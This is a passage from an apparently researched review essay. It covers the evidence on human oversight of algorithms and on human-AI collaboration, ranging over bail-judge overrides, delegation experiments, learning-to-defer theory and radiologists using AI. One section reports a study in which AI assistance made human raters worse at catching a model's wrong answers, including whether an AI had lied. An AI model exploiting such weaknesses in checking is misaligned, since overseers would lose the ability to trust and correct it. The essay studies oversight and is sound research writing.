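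To look for explanations, Angelova and colleagues compared the judges who were at least 90% likely to be worse than the algorithm with all the others. The second group is broader than the top 10%, and they call this part of their evidence suggestive. A judge's results in the first half of their cases predicted their results in the second half, so the differences in performance were not just luck.

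Years of experience, a law degree and political affiliation did not predict which judges did better, and neither did how often they overrode the algorithm. Former police officers were 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group. This was the only statistically significant result among several characteristics, and only barely, so it may be due to chance.

The better and weaker judges also used the algorithm's inputs in almost the same way. The economists built a model that predicted each group's decisions from these inputs alone. The better judges outperformed the model of their decisions, while the weaker judges did worse than theirs, so whatever else the judges considered improved the first group's decisions and worsened the second's.

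Weaker judges were harder on defendants whose reports showed no telephone number or an out-of-state address, although neither is a good predictor of risk. They paid less attention to the pretrial officer's warnings, which are more informative. They also set cash bail more often (by 10 points), while the better judges more often ordered supervision (by 13 points) or drug and alcohol conditions (by 9 points). In a survey that 28 of the judges answered, the better ones reported giving more weight to mental health, addiction and money, and less to race. Supervision and treatment may themselves prevent misconduct, so the better judges may have succeeded partly by changing what defendants did, not only by predicting it.

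Recent events also swayed some judges. After a judge heard the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, that judge's release rate for unrelated defendants fell by 5.4 percentage points over the next four shifts, even though another judge had usually released the person arrested. Misconduct among released defendants barely changed, so the extra caution achieved little. Release rates fell by 5.6 points among the weaker judges and did not fall among the better ones, but both estimates are imprecise and the gap between them is a little under two standard errors.

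### The case for discretion

Defenders of discretion argue first that judges know things the algorithm does not. A points table cannot reflect that a defendant started addiction treatment last week. The results of the better and weaker judges show that such knowledge can help a judge improve on the algorithm but can just as easily mislead. However, these judges decided from paperwork. Judges who question defendants might learn more useful information, or might only have more irrelevant impressions to react to.

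A second argument is that a court owes each defendant a judgment of their own case, whereas a score describes people who resemble them. Evidence of accuracy cannot refute this, because the claim is about what defendants are owed. But a five-minute hearing without questions hardly provides such a judgment, and discretion can also lead courts to treat similar people differently. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, used a natural experiment in which bail judges received recommendations in some cases but not others. Albright found that the recommendations widened the gap in lenient bail between Black and white defendants with identical risk scores, because some judges followed the lenient recommendations more than others did. According to Hell Gate's *NYC Judges Have a Tool to Help Them Rule on Pretrial Detention*, the Data Collaborative for Justice found that New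 York judges were more likely to ignore a recommendation of release when the defendant was Black.

The algorithm does not guarantee equal treatment either. Angelova and colleagues compared white and non-white defendants with the same underlying risk and found that about a third of judges had smaller racial gaps in release rates than the algorithm. These judges tended to be more accurate than the others, so greater accuracy did not mean less equal treatment here.

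Another reason to leave the decision to a judge is that a judge, unlike software, can be held accountable for it. But the public holds judges to account mainly for one visible type of mistake, releasing a defendant who then commits a violent crime. If a judge jails someone who would have returned to court without trouble, nobody ever finds out, which is the selective-labels problem again. A judge who fears blame therefore has a reason to detain too many people.

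Albright found evidence of this pressure in bail decisions, where a lenient recommendation raised the number of lenient decisions in borderline cases by 30–40%. An earlier abstract of *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations* suggests that the recommendation gave judges reputational cover in case a release went wrong. If so, the algorithm changed decisions partly by protecting judges from blame, not only by giving them information. Accountability may still be worth having, but it does not automatically make decisions more accurate.

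The last argument is that the data behind the algorithm are flawed. The city developed its points table on defendants whom judges had released, so the table reflects earlier judges' choices. It also counts arrests, which depend on where the police look as well as on what people do. Despite the first flaw, the algorithm outperformed most judges, even in a comparison that included estimated outcomes for detained defendants. The reliance on arrests is harder to dismiss, because the study also counts new arrests as misconduct, so any bias in policing could make the algorithm look better than it is. The results were similar when the economists counted only missed court dates, which do not depend on a police officer's decision to arrest. This weakens the objection but does not fully answer it, because past arrests still affect the scores.

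### Why people want the last word

People value the power to adjust a forecast even when they can hardly use it. In experiments from 2015, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey let participants choose between their own forecasts and an algorithm's. Most chose the algorithm if they knew nothing about its record. After seeing it make mistakes, they were much more likely to prefer human forecasts, even if they had seen people make larger ones. The researchers called this algorithm aversion.

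Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2016) then tested a remedy in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*. In the first of three studies, 288 people predicted the percentile ranks of 20 real high-school students on a mathematics test and earned up to $5 for accuracy. They could use a statistical model but knew that it was off by 17.5 percentiles on average. One group had to choose between the model's unchanged forecasts and their own. If they chose the model, people in a second group could adjust each forecast by up to 10 percentiles, and those in a third could change 10 of the 20 forecasts by any amount. A fourth group saw all the model's forecasts and could use them as they liked.

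People were considerably more willing to choose the model when they could modify it, and they made better forecasts as a result. In the second study, the size of the permitted change made little difference, which suggests that people wanted some control rather than as much as possible. In the third study, people who could adjust the model were more satisfied, thought better of it and were more likely to choose it again. People whose adjustments were limited also performed better in the long run. People also liked another participant's forecasts better when they could edit them, so the preference is not specific to machines.

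These results are compatible with the evidence from the bail court because the comparisons differ. Dietvorst and colleagues acknowledge that people's adjustments often make an algorithm's forecasts worse. Being able to adjust the forecasts still improved the results, because many participants would otherwise have rejected the model and relied on their own weaker forecasts. The bail study compares judges with an algorithm that nobody can reject. Letting people override an algorithm can therefore produce better results than if they refuse to use it, but worse results than using the algorithm alone.

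Letting judges adjust an algorithm's score by a small, capped amount might secure most of the acceptance while reducing accuracy less than full power to overrule would. Nobody has shown that this would work in a court. The study participants had only a few dollars at stake and could see that their changes were trivial, whereas a judge who can move a score only slightly may still have to jail someone they believe should be released.

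### Checking an AI's answers

While a bail judge corrects a number, people who check a language model's work have to evaluate a written answer that may be convincing but wrong. *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, the October 2026 study that found a large potential gain from combining human and AI judgments, also measured how AI assistance affects this kind of checking. Sampura Research led the study, whose co-authors include one at Stanford University and one at the UK AI Security Institute. The 416 raters judged, for example, whether a robot's plan was safe or whether an AI had lied.

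Some raters worked unaided. Others saw up to three candidate answers from Anthropic's Sonnet model, in random order and with short reasons. In a third version, Google's Gemini split the question into parts and answered those where its confidence was high, leaving the rest to the rater. The researchers took the most common answer among three raters as the human verdict.

| Share of human verdicts that were right | Unaided | With Sonnet's candidate answers | With Gemini's partial answers |
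|---|---|---|---|
| All questions | 62.5% | 61.7% | 64.5% |
| Questions that Sonnet alone got wrong | 36.7% | 20.6% | – |
| Questions that Gemini alone got wrong | 36.2% | – | 21.8% |

Sonnet's assistance barely changed overall accuracy because two effects nearly cancelled out. On questions that Sonnet got right, its assistance raised human accuracy by 7.3 points. Per 1,000 questions, people gave about 48 more right answers where the model was right and 56 fewer where it was wrong. This is bad for oversight, because a checker adds value only by being right when the model is wrong. On detailed robot plans that were unsafe, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with candidate answers and to 84.9% with partial answers.

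Raters could have done better. On the questions about lying, when the answer Sonnet ranked highest was wrong but another on the list was right, only 11% of those who picked from the list chose the right one. They didn't know which answer Sonnet preferred, so they were not merely deferring to its ranking. The wrong answers were probably also more persuasive. Gemini often left little to work out, and on a test of cultural knowledge it had already filled in 96% of the parts.

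The study did not establish that it had assigned people to the three versions at random, so the differences may partly reflect who took part. The study also counted a question as one the model got wrong if the model erred when working alone, regardless of what it then showed the raters, so the 20.6% is not exactly the share of errors that people caught after seeing them. This matters for one set of factual questions, because the model could search the web when working alone but not when assisting. Human accuracy on that set fell by 26 points, and poor advice may explain much of the drop.

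In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 people completed programming tasks with an AI agent, and they were often highly confident while missing defects that produced no warning. The agent's work was sometimes correct, sometimes visibly broken and sometimes silently flawed in this way. Some participants ran only generic checks, and others found evidence of the defect but misread it.

### What European law requires

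The European Union has made human oversight a legal duty for AI systems that it classes as high-risk. The rule is Article 14 of the AI Act of 2024, and the law firm Osborne Clarke has published the Act with this year's changes marked, in *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026). Article 14 requires developers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the people in charge must be able to:

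- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it malfunctions;
- stay aware of the tendency to rely too much on its output;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- stop it safely.

When a system identifies someone from biometric data, such as their face, two qualified people must separately confirm the match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing, migration and border control.

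None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on 2 August 2026, but in July the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them because technical standards and national supervisory bodies were not ready. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to stand-alone systems in areas such as employment, education and migration, and from 2 August 2028 to AI built into regulated products. Systems already in use by then are exempt unless their design changes significantly, but those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030.

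Article 14 covers understanding and overreliance as well as a stop button. But it does not require anyone to show that the overseer's decisions improve on the system's, and the evidence gives little reason to assume that they will. The city's judges could override the scores, were trained in the scoring system and had a list of the factors behind each score, but most of them still made the results worse. Warning people about overreliance may not be enough either. In the 416-person study, Sonnet's confidence was hidden and its answers were shuffled to discourage deference, but people still corrected fewer errors.

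Taking away the right to overrule would also do harm, because judges who outperform the algorithm could no longer correct it. Angelova and colleagues conclude that no single oversight policy suits every decision-maker. They suggest teaching judges which facts matter that the algorithm doesn't use, and telling them what happened to the people they released. An authority could also measure each overseer's results, as the economists did, or decide beforehand who handles which cases.

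Overriding single decisions is also different from stopping a system that has failed. The bail study measures how well judges overrule an algorithm that is working normally. It doesn't test what happens when the software reads the wrong person's record or gives everyone the same score. A person who slightly lowers accuracy in ordinary cases may still be worth having for such a failure, provided they notice it.

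## Experiments on who assigns the work, the person or the AI

With delegation, one partner decides who will handle a case before seeing the other's answer, and whoever receives the case gives the final answer. A bail judge, by contrast, sees the algorithm's recommendation before deciding whether to follow it. The joint result of delegation therefore depends on whether each case goes to the partner more likely to get it right. When researchers let people and an AI pass photographs to each other, the pair outperformed the AI alone only if the AI assigned the work.

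### Photographs that either partner could pass on

Fügener, Grahl and colleagues (2022), in *Cognitive Challenges in Human–Artificial Intelligence Collaboration*, recruited 449 people through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. The task was to classify 100 photographs of everyday objects and animals. For each photograph, people chose among ten categories illustrated with sample pictures. They earned a 50-cent fee plus five cents for every right answer.

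The AI was GoogLeNet Inception v3, an image classifier. It gives every category a score that can be read as the probability that the category is correct. Its top scores averaged 0.769 and it classified 77 of the photographs correctly, so overall its confidence matched its accuracy.

The researchers randomly divided people into three groups. In the first, 149 people worked alone. In the second, 154 people could click a button to delegate a photograph to the AI. They knew the AI's overall accuracy but did not see its answer, which counted as their own and earned the same pay. In the third, which had 146 people, the AI assigned the work. It kept a photograph if its top score was at least 0.717, the average accuracy of people working alone, and otherwise left the photograph to the person.

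| Who assigned the photographs | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Nobody (person alone) | 71.7% |
| Nobody (AI alone) | 77.0% |
| The person | 74.0% |
| The AI | 87.0% |
| Perfect assignment, with hindsight | 89.9% |

People who could delegate to the AI scored 2.4 points higher than people working alone, but this difference could be due to chance, and they still did worse than the AI alone. When the AI delegated, the pair achieved synergy, scoring ten points above the AI alone and closing about three-quarters of the gap between the AI alone and perfect assignment. Only 3 of the 146 pairs scored below the AI alone, so even most of the weaker workers improved its results. Any cutoff between 0.65 and 0.81 gave an accuracy above 84%, so the exact value hardly mattered.

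The people in the AI-led group classified all 100 photographs without knowing that an AI was assigning anything, and Fügener and colleagues applied the AI's rule afterwards. This allows a clean comparison of who assigns better, but it doesn't show how people behave when an AI sends them only the photographs that are hard for it to classify. Without the easy cases, they might concentrate more because the work is less dull, or they might tire sooner.

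In 2021 the researchers repeated the task with low-resolution images, which made it harder. The AI's accuracy fell to 54%, while people working alone scored 48%. Delegating every image on which the AI's score was below 0.50 would still have brought the pair to about 63%, because the scores helped to show which images the AI got wrong.

### Why people delegated the wrong photographs

Fügener and colleagues attribute the failure to a lack of metaknowledge, or knowledge of what one does and doesn't know. On the 59 easier photographs, which at least 70% of people working alone had classified correctly, people delegated more often as difficulty rose. On the 41 harder ones, where they most needed help, how often they delegated had no detectable relation to difficulty.

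Two other possible explanations were that people did not know a good strategy for delegating or did not want to use the AI. A second experiment with 453 new participants tested both. Everyone rated their certainty about each photograph from 1 to 4. One group delegated as it liked, another received advice to delegate every photograph rated below 4, and for a third group the software delegated those photographs automatically.

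The advice raised the share of photographs delegated from 13% to 34%, but accuracy only rose from 74.8% to 76.7%. With automatic delegation it was 77.5%, practically the same as the AI's 77.0%. People did not behave as if they were averse to algorithms, since they followed the advice and consistently delegated the photographs they felt least sure about. Knowing a good strategy was not enough because, on hard photographs, their certainty was almost unrelated to the actual difficulty.

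This is evidence against a general refusal to use the AI, but some reluctance may remain. Without advice, people kept many photographs that they rated 3, although they knew that the AI's overall accuracy was 77%. They got 68% of these photographs right. People in the automatic group reported higher certainty than the difficulty of the photographs explained, and Fügener and colleagues suspect that some did so to keep photographs for themselves.

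People's sense of their own ability was also useful, though much less so than the AI's scores. In the group without advice, people got 43% of the photographs right when they rated their certainty 1 and kept the photograph anyway, and 87% when they rated it 4. Delegating 34% of photographs at random would have given about 73.5% accuracy, roughly three points below what people with advice achieved.

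### Information that improves delegation

Showing people how they and the AI had done made no difference. In a further experiment by Fügener and colleagues, 289 people either received no feedback or saw their own answer, the AI's answer and the correct one after each photograph. Both groups delegated about 12% of photographs, with accuracies of 53% and 54%. Both scores were far lower than in 2018, which the researchers attributed partly to careless work during the COVID-19 pandemic, so the experiment provides little evidence about what attentive people could learn.

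Taudien, Fügener and colleagues, in *Enhancing AI Use*, combined this feedback with a second piece of information. Their 560 participants each decided whether to delegate 100 images. Some saw the AI's certainty before deciding, some learned afterwards whether the AI had been right, some got both and some neither. The supplement to *Enhancing AI Use* gives these results:

| Information about the AI | Images delegated | Decisions that made effective use of the AI |
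|---|---|---|
| None | 19.5% | 6.9% |
| Certainty beforehand | 25.0% | 8.4% |
| Outcome afterwards | 17.5% | 6.0% |
| Both | 29.2% | 9.6% |

Certainty alone made people delegate more, but did not reliably make delegation more effective. Seeing only outcomes made it less effective. Only the two together produced a clear improvement, and the benefit of combining them was greater in the second half of the images, which is consistent with people learning.

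Taudien and colleagues reason that people learn from the certainty score what to expect from the AI on a particular image, and learn from the outcome whether such expectations are justified. Someone who sees only outcomes notices the AI's mistakes but cannot tell when to expect the next one. This fits the pattern Berger and colleagues found for explanations and feedback. The improvement was modest, and people who saw both the score and the outcome still kept seven in ten images for themselves.

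Another approach is to improve people's judgement of themselves. *Knowing (Not) to Know* describes two experiments in which professionals could make each prediction themselves or delegate it to an AI. In one, 149 German estate agents predicted apartment listing prices. In the other, 200 finance and insurance professionals predicted whether borrowers would repay loans. Before starting, a randomly chosen group in each experiment saw charts and examples of how the AI generally weighed each factor. They received no feedback on their predictions.

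People who saw the charts judged their own ability more accurately, so they delegated more often and more effectively. This happened mainly when the AI's reasoning differed from their own and made them less overconfident. For example, a loan officer might notice that the AI gives heavy weight to whether an applicant is a new client, and begin to doubt their own assessments of new clients. The same effect could be harmful if the AI's reasoning were wrong and the officer's confidence were justified.

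These results suggest the problem is not limited to untrained online workers. But all of these tasks consist of short, separate cases, and a bad decision about one photograph costs only five cents. Delegation inside a longer project, such as an advertising campaign, is harder to judge. *Metacognitive Scaffolds Create Productive Friction for AI-Assisted Knowledge Work* (2026) notes that when an AI completes many steps on its own, people have fewer chances to intervene, so their initial instructions and final checks matter more. According to *Choose Your Agent* (2026), researchers have typically studied delegation in isolated tasks where they can arrange for the partners to complement each other.

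### The rule behind learning to defer

The AI in the photograph experiment compared its score with the same number, 0.717, for every image. This ignores the fact that a person may be excellent at recognising dogs and poor at recognising tools. Learning to defer is a branch of machine learning that estimates the person's chance of being right case by case. Mozannar and Sontag (2020), in *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert*, give the rule that minimises errors. Send case *x* to the person if

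P(person is right on *x*) > P(AI's best answer is right on *x*),

and otherwise let the AI answer. If the person's time has a cost, one subtracts it from the left side, in units of accuracy. With several people available, the AI should compare itself with whoever is most likely to be right on that case, as *Beyond Augmented-Action Surrogates for Multi-Expert Learning-to-Defer* (2026) proves. If the left side is the same for every case, the formula becomes Chow's rule, an older method for deciding when a classifier should decline to answer. *In Defense of Softmax Parametrization for Calibrated and Consistent Learning to Defer* (2023) explains this connection. The AI in the photograph experiment was in effect using Chow's rule.

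Suppose that an AI alone classifies 80 of 100 images correctly, a person alone classifies 70 correctly, and both get 8 of the same images wrong. Both are then right on 58 images, only the AI on 22, and only the person on 12. Perfect routing sends those 12 to the person and those 22 to the AI, for a score of 92. Randomly assigning half the images to each partner yields about 75, which is worse than using the AI for everything.

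In practice, the pair's score falls somewhere between these, because nobody knows in advance which partner will be right. For example, the AI might hand the person the 20 images where it estimates that its own chance of being right is lower than the person's. If the AI would have got 6 of them right and the person gets 14 right, the pair scores 88. The pair achieves synergy because the person, though weaker overall, is stronger on those 20 images.

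To apply the rule, the AI needs estimates of both chances, which it can learn from past cases that record both the correct answer and the person's. Mozannar and Sontag treat "pass this to the person" as one more answer the AI can choose. Training always rewards the AI for favouring the correct category, and also rewards it for passing a case on if the person was right. If the AI's best category has a 60% chance of being right and the person has an 80% chance, an ideally trained model outputs 0.33 for the category and 0.44 for passing the case on, which are the two chances divided by 1.8 (one plus the person's chance). The division does not change which output is larger, so choosing the larger one follows the rule.

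A simpler method is to train the AI by itself and then compare its confidence with an estimate of the person's. Mozannar and Sontag show how this can fail. Their example has two groups of cases, and the person is perfect on the larger one. The AI can only separate categories with a straight boundary. If it is trained alone, it is fitted to both groups and probably does badly on both. If it is trained with the person's answers, it can leave the larger group to the person and specialise in the smaller one. The best AI for a team may therefore be less accurate on its own than an AI trained alone.

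This method needs a record of the person's past performance, which may no longer apply if the person improves, gets tired or hands over to a colleague. When an AI sorts mammograms for radiologists, it is also unclear in practice whether they read hard cases as well when they receive mostly hard ones.

### A maze with two players

Language models can also decide when to involve a person without any special training in deferral. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Who Takes the Lead?*, tested this in a small maze with two figures, one controlled by a model and one by a person. The team wins when either figure reaches the target, and only one figure can move per turn. On each turn the model has three options:

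- move its own figure;
- give the move to the person and recommend a direction;
- give the move to the person without a recommendation.

The model receives the whole maze as a list of open passages, while the person sees only the area around their own figure. The person can ignore a recommendation but cannot take a turn unless the model offers one. The model's route to the target is two steps shorter than the person's, the same length, or two steps longer, depending on the starting positions. The instructions don't include which figure is closer, so the model has to work this out.

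Li and colleagues first had four models try to solve 50 mazes alone. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol, Cohere's Command A+ and the open-weight Qwen 3.8 27B solved nearly all of them, whereas Command R, an older Cohere model, solved 22%. Four people then played 120 games each, for a total of 480, with 40 games for each combination of model and type of starting position.

| Model | First moves given to the person: model's route shorter | Routes equal | Person's route shorter |
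|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.6 Sol | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Qwen 3.8 27B | 0% | 0% | 82.5% |
| Command A+ | 5% | 2.5% | 77.5% |
| Command R | 30% | 55% | 42.5% |

The three strong models involved the person when it helped and almost never otherwise. Command R involved the person fairly often, but no more often when the person was closer. Its overall rate of human involvement alone could make Command R look like the most collaborative of the four, but much of that involvement served no purpose.

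The four human players were also co-authors, so they knew what the paper was testing. This could have affected how well the teams did, but not the figures in the table, because the model makes its first choice before the person has done anything. A bigger limitation is that the games used only ten maze seeds, each played with all four people. The study also tested only four models, too few to show that greater ability causes better allocation.

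When the person started closer, the teams with GPT 5.6 Sol and Qwen took an average of about 5.5 and 5.2 turns to finish. The model's own figure would have needed at least seven turns, so involving the person made the team faster than the model could have been alone. Li and colleagues did not test people playing alone, so it is unclear whether this was synergy.

No model began a game by handing the person a move without recommending a direction. The models therefore influenced the direction even when the person moved, which made sense because only the models could see the whole maze. The person's advantage in these games was a better position, which a model can calculate from a map. The maze does not test the harder problem of recognising that a person knows more about a case, which the rule for learning to defer requires.

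### When the AI organises the whole job

Tang, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *Human Tool*, go further and let the AI run an entire project. AI agents often "call" software tools, which means that they send a request, receive a result and carry on. Tang and colleagues had an agent call on a person in much the same way:

1. The person fills in a questionnaire about their skills, their knowledge and preferences, and which decisions they want to keep.
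2. The AI breaks the job into small steps and marks each one as work for itself or for the person.
3. It asks the person for an idea, a preference or an approval when a step requires one, and builds the reply into the work.

Of the study's 32 participants, half planned trips within a budget and other constraints, and half wrote story outlines. Everyone did two 15-minute tasks, one with Human Tool and one with an ordinary chat assistant that they directed themselves. The researchers balanced the order in which participants used the two systems. Both systems used GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, with the same interface and the same planning or outlining tool.

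The travel plans scored 86.7% for accuracy with Human Tool and 72.7% with the ordinary assistant. An AI grader gave the stories an average of 68.4 points with Human Tool and 58.6 with the ordinary assistant. Twenty human raters also preferred the Human Tool stories, choosing them in 61% of comparisons and the ordinary assistant's in 37%. Story writers reported about a fifth less mental effort with Human Tool. Trip planners also reported less, but that difference could be due to chance.

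The gains are large for such a small study, but the study does not show that the AI's leadership caused them. The ordinary assistant lacked the questionnaire, the step-by-step breakdown and the detailed guidance on how to talk to the person, any of which might have helped just as much with the person in charge. Tang and colleagues did not test the person alone or the AI alone, so they could not measure augmentation or synergy. They also report only the statistically significant results.

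Tang and colleagues conclude from interviews that people kept a sense of authorship, for example because the system preserved a writer's storyline while tightening its structure. But some participants felt "carried along" by the AI's guidance, and the researchers suggest adding checkpoints that make the person's control more explicit. An AI that takes over the writing may weaken the sense of authorship more. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) cites research in which people who published text ghostwritten by an AI felt less ownership of it, and warns that delegating an activity can make it less valuable to someone even when the result is good.

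A more basic objection is that this arrangement reduces people to instruments, because the AI decides when it needs human judgement and a person can hardly object to a choice the AI made without asking. Fügener and colleagues acknowledge a similar loss of control when an AI assigns photographs, but suggest the AI would be less like a boss than an assistant who clears away routine work.

Tang and colleagues reply that "tool" describes how the system coordinates the work and does not lower the person's authority or responsibility. They judge the system by whether people find it useful and satisfying and feel the result is theirs, so people remain "the ultimate locus of value". They also argue that making a few decisions that shape the whole plan can express a person's agency better than supervising constantly.

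This reply is more convincing about whose interests the system serves than about who decides. The AI called on the participants for help, but the task was their own, so they also benefited from the result. An employee whom an AI calls on to meet a manager's targets would have no such assurance. People can say in the questionnaire which decisions they want to keep, but the AI still judges whether a particular step is one of them. To have real authority, people would also need to be able to see and reopen the decisions the AI made without them.

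## Radiologists who combine their reading with an AI's

In the photograph experiments, each case went to one partner, who answered without seeing the other's answer. A radiologist who uses AI usually has to combine their own reading of an image with the AI's into one diagnosis. In an experiment with chest X-rays, the AI outperformed most of the radiologists, but using it left their average accuracy unchanged, because many of them became more accurate on some images and less accurate on others.

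### The chest X-ray experiment

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues asked 227 radiologists to read X-rays of 324 past patients from Stanford University's healthcare system. Most worked for companies that read images remotely for hospitals, and 33 worked for a Vietnamese hospital group. For each possible finding, the radiologists used a slider to estimate the probability that the patient had it and decided whether to recommend treatment or follow-up.

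The AI was CheXpert, an image classifier from 2019 trained on 224,316 chest X-rays. It uses only the image and gives a probability for each finding. Radiologists normally also have the patient's clinical history, which includes the referring doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. In the experiment, radiologists read some X-rays with neither the history nor the AI's predictions, some with only the history, some with only the predictions and some with both.

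Most of the radiologists (159) saw each patient only once. The Vietnamese group read the same 60 patients under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings of the same patient. The remaining 35 read 50 patients first without the AI and then with it. Beforehand, everyone studied 50 examples of the AI's output and learned how the AI had compared with radiologists in earlier research.

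Many chest conditions have no definitive test, so Agarwal and colleagues measured accuracy as agreement with the average judgement of five experienced chest radiologists. The main results cover two broad findings: cloudy areas in the lungs, and abnormalities of the heart and the centre of the chest.

On these findings the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. The researchers measured accuracy as the chance that a reader gives an X-ray with the finding a higher score than one without it. Guessing would give 0.5, and a perfect reader would get 1. The AI's accuracy was 0.85. A statistical formula that combined its predictions with the radiologists' reached 0.88, so the radiologists' predictions contained information that the AI's lacked, and synergy was possible.

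When radiologists saw the AI's predictions, the gap between their probability estimates and the AI's shrank by 18.3%, but on average they came no closer to the panel's verdict. They also took about 4% longer. Seeing the clinical history, by contrast, reduced their average error by 4.0%. Most of the radiologists would have been more accurate if they had copied the AI's predictions.

Seeing the AI's prediction did not change radiologists' accuracy on average, because gains in some cases offset losses in others. Accuracy rose when the AI was confident that a finding was absent and fell when the AI was unsure. The prediction also helped radiologists who were unsure themselves, but it reduced the accuracy of those who were already confident that a finding was absent.

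Carelessness is an unlikely explanation. The participants were as accurate as the radiologists who had originally diagnosed these patients, and bonuses for accuracy made no significant difference. They did not dismiss the AI either, since only 16% of those who answered a closing survey thought it inaccurate. But, as in most such experiments, they received no feedback on whether they or the AI had been right. CheXpert is also an old system now, so its lead over 78% of radiologists is weak evidence about the AI that hospitals can buy today.

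### Two errors in combining opinions

To find out what went wrong, Agarwal and colleagues compared the radiologists with someone who combines the evidence correctly. Such a person starts with their own odds that a finding is present and multiplies them by the strength of the AI's evidence, meaning how much more likely the AI's prediction would be if the finding were present than if it were absent. In logarithms, multiplication becomes addition, and the researchers gave each part a weight:

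log(new odds) = *b* × log(strength of the AI's evidence) + *d* × log(own odds).

Both weights would be 1 if the radiologists combined the evidence correctly. The estimates were 0.26 for *b* and 0.88 for *d*, so the radiologists gave the AI about a quarter of the correct weight. Suppose a radiologist thinks a finding has a 20% chance of being present, and the AI supplies independent evidence that should multiply the odds by eight. The probability should rise to 67%, but with the estimated weights it rises to only 34%.

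The harm came from correlation neglect, which means treating two opinions as independent when they rest partly on the same evidence. The radiologists updated on the AI's opinion as if it were not based on the same X-ray they had read. Underweighting the AI's opinion wastes information, but it cannot explain the harm, because someone who moves too little in the right direction still ends up closer to the correct answer.

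Treating the AI's prediction as fresh evidence can push a radiologist's estimate in the wrong direction. Suppose that 10% of patients have a certain finding and the AI gives a patient a 30% chance of having it. For someone who has not seen the X-ray, that is a reason for concern. But a radiologist who has noticed a faint shadow and put the chance at 50% should perhaps lower it, because an AI that detected the same shadow would probably have given a higher figure if the finding were real. A radiologist who treats the 30% as fresh evidence raises the estimate instead, because 30% is above the 10% rate among all patients. In the data, radiologists who saw an AI prediction between 20% and 60% raised their probabilities on average, although combining the information correctly would have lowered them.

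Agarwal and colleagues then sorted readings by what would happen if the radiologist treated the AI's evidence as independent. The error is the distance between the radiologist's probability and the panel's verdict, which is either 0 or 1.

| Effect of assuming independence | Share of readings | Actual change in error with AI | Change if combined correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moves the right way, and not too far | 25.1% | −0.095 | −0.208 |
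| Moves the right way, but too far | 52.4% | +0.032 | −0.010 |
| Moves the wrong way | 22.5% | +0.042 | −0.085 |

The improvement in the first row is large, but the other two rows cover three-quarters of the readings, and their smaller losses cancel it out. Correctly combining the radiologist's reading with the AI's would have reduced the error in every row.

These explanations depend on a statistical estimate of what each radiologist already knew, and Agarwal and colleagues had not registered this part of the analysis in advance. But the model that included both errors fit clearly better than the two alternatives they tested. The radiologists also differed widely, and 48% improved with the AI.

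### What re-analyses of the data add

In *Learning from an Unknown DGP* (July 2026), three other economists, Kovach, Martin and Tserenjigmid, reanalysed the radiologists' answers and questioned the formula itself. With the weights above, the formula predicts that evidence that should multiply the odds by eight will move a radiologist from 50% to 63%, but from 2% to only about 5%. It therefore predicts small changes of mind among people who were nearly certain. Kovach and colleagues instead found signs that, when the AI was fairly confident, radiologists moved most if it contradicted a firm opinion, and less if they had been undecided.

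The pattern was much clearer in Kovach and colleagues' own experiment, in which 377 people judged from photographs whether someone was over 21 and then saw an AI's verdict. A version of the odds formula captured 42% of the predictable variation in how people changed their minds. Two simpler rules, in which people move part of the way towards a belief that fits the AI's verdict, each captured over 90%. However, the AI's verdict was only "more likely over 21" or "more likely under 21", whereas the radiologists saw exact probabilities. The researchers also found that people in both experiments gave the AI too little weight, so their results cast more doubt on the shape of the formula than on the underweighting.

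A second re-analysis, *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (Martin, 2026), examines who benefits. It covers all 15 findings for which the AI made predictions and counts any probability above 50% as a "yes". By this measure, the radiologists were right 90.09% of the time without the AI and 90.61% with it. Both figures are high, probably because most of the findings are absent from most X-rays. The half-point gain is small enough to be consistent with the original conclusion.

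Radiologists who were less accurate on their own tended to gain more. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence matched their accuracy more closely gained more, by about half a percentage point for each standard deviation in the closeness of the match. This resembles the photograph experiments, where people delegated badly because they misjudged what they knew. The link between confidence and gains is only a correlation, though, and it isn't statistically significant in several subsets of the data.

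### A model of overlapping evidence

Amin, Bennouna and colleagues (2026), in *A Bayesian Framework for Human–AI Collaboration*, turn these ideas into a general model. One of their examples shows why it matters whether two opinions are independent. A disease affects one person in 1,000. A doctor and an AI each detect 70% of cases and wrongly flag 1% of healthy people. A patient with one positive opinion has a 6.5% chance of having the disease, and a second, independent positive opinion raises the chance to 83.1%. If the AI only repeated the doctor's evidence, the chance would stay at 6.5%, but a doctor with correlation neglect would believe it was 83.1%.

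The model's central result is an equation:

gain from assistance = value of the AI's new information − penalty for misusing it.

The first term is the improvement that a perfect reasoner would get from the AI's opinion, given what the person already knows. The second is the loss from combining the two opinions imperfectly. If the loss is larger than the improvement, the person does better without the AI.

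To put numbers on the two terms, Amin and colleagues imagine that the person and the AI are estimating a quantity, such as the price of a house. Each has collected some clues from a common pool. Two measures describe the situation:

- Precision, written τ, is 1 divided by the variance of an estimate's error. More clues give a higher precision.
- Information overlap, written λ, is the share of the AI's clues that the person already has. At 0 everything the AI contributes is new, and at 1 nothing is.

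Suppose the knowledge available to everyone has a precision of 1, the person's clues have a precision of 4, and the AI's clues have a precision of 2. The loss is the average squared error, which equals 1 divided by the total precision when a single source is used well. The person alone has a loss of 1/(1 + 4) = 0.200, and the AI alone has a loss of 1/(1 + 2) = 0.333.

Now the person sees the AI's estimate and, through correlation neglect, treats it as independent. They take a weighted average of general knowledge, their own estimate and the AI's, with weights of 1/7, 4/7 and 2/7. Let *T* be the total precision of 7. If the estimates really were independent, the loss would be 1/*T*. Shared clues make the two estimates err in the same direction, which adds a second term:

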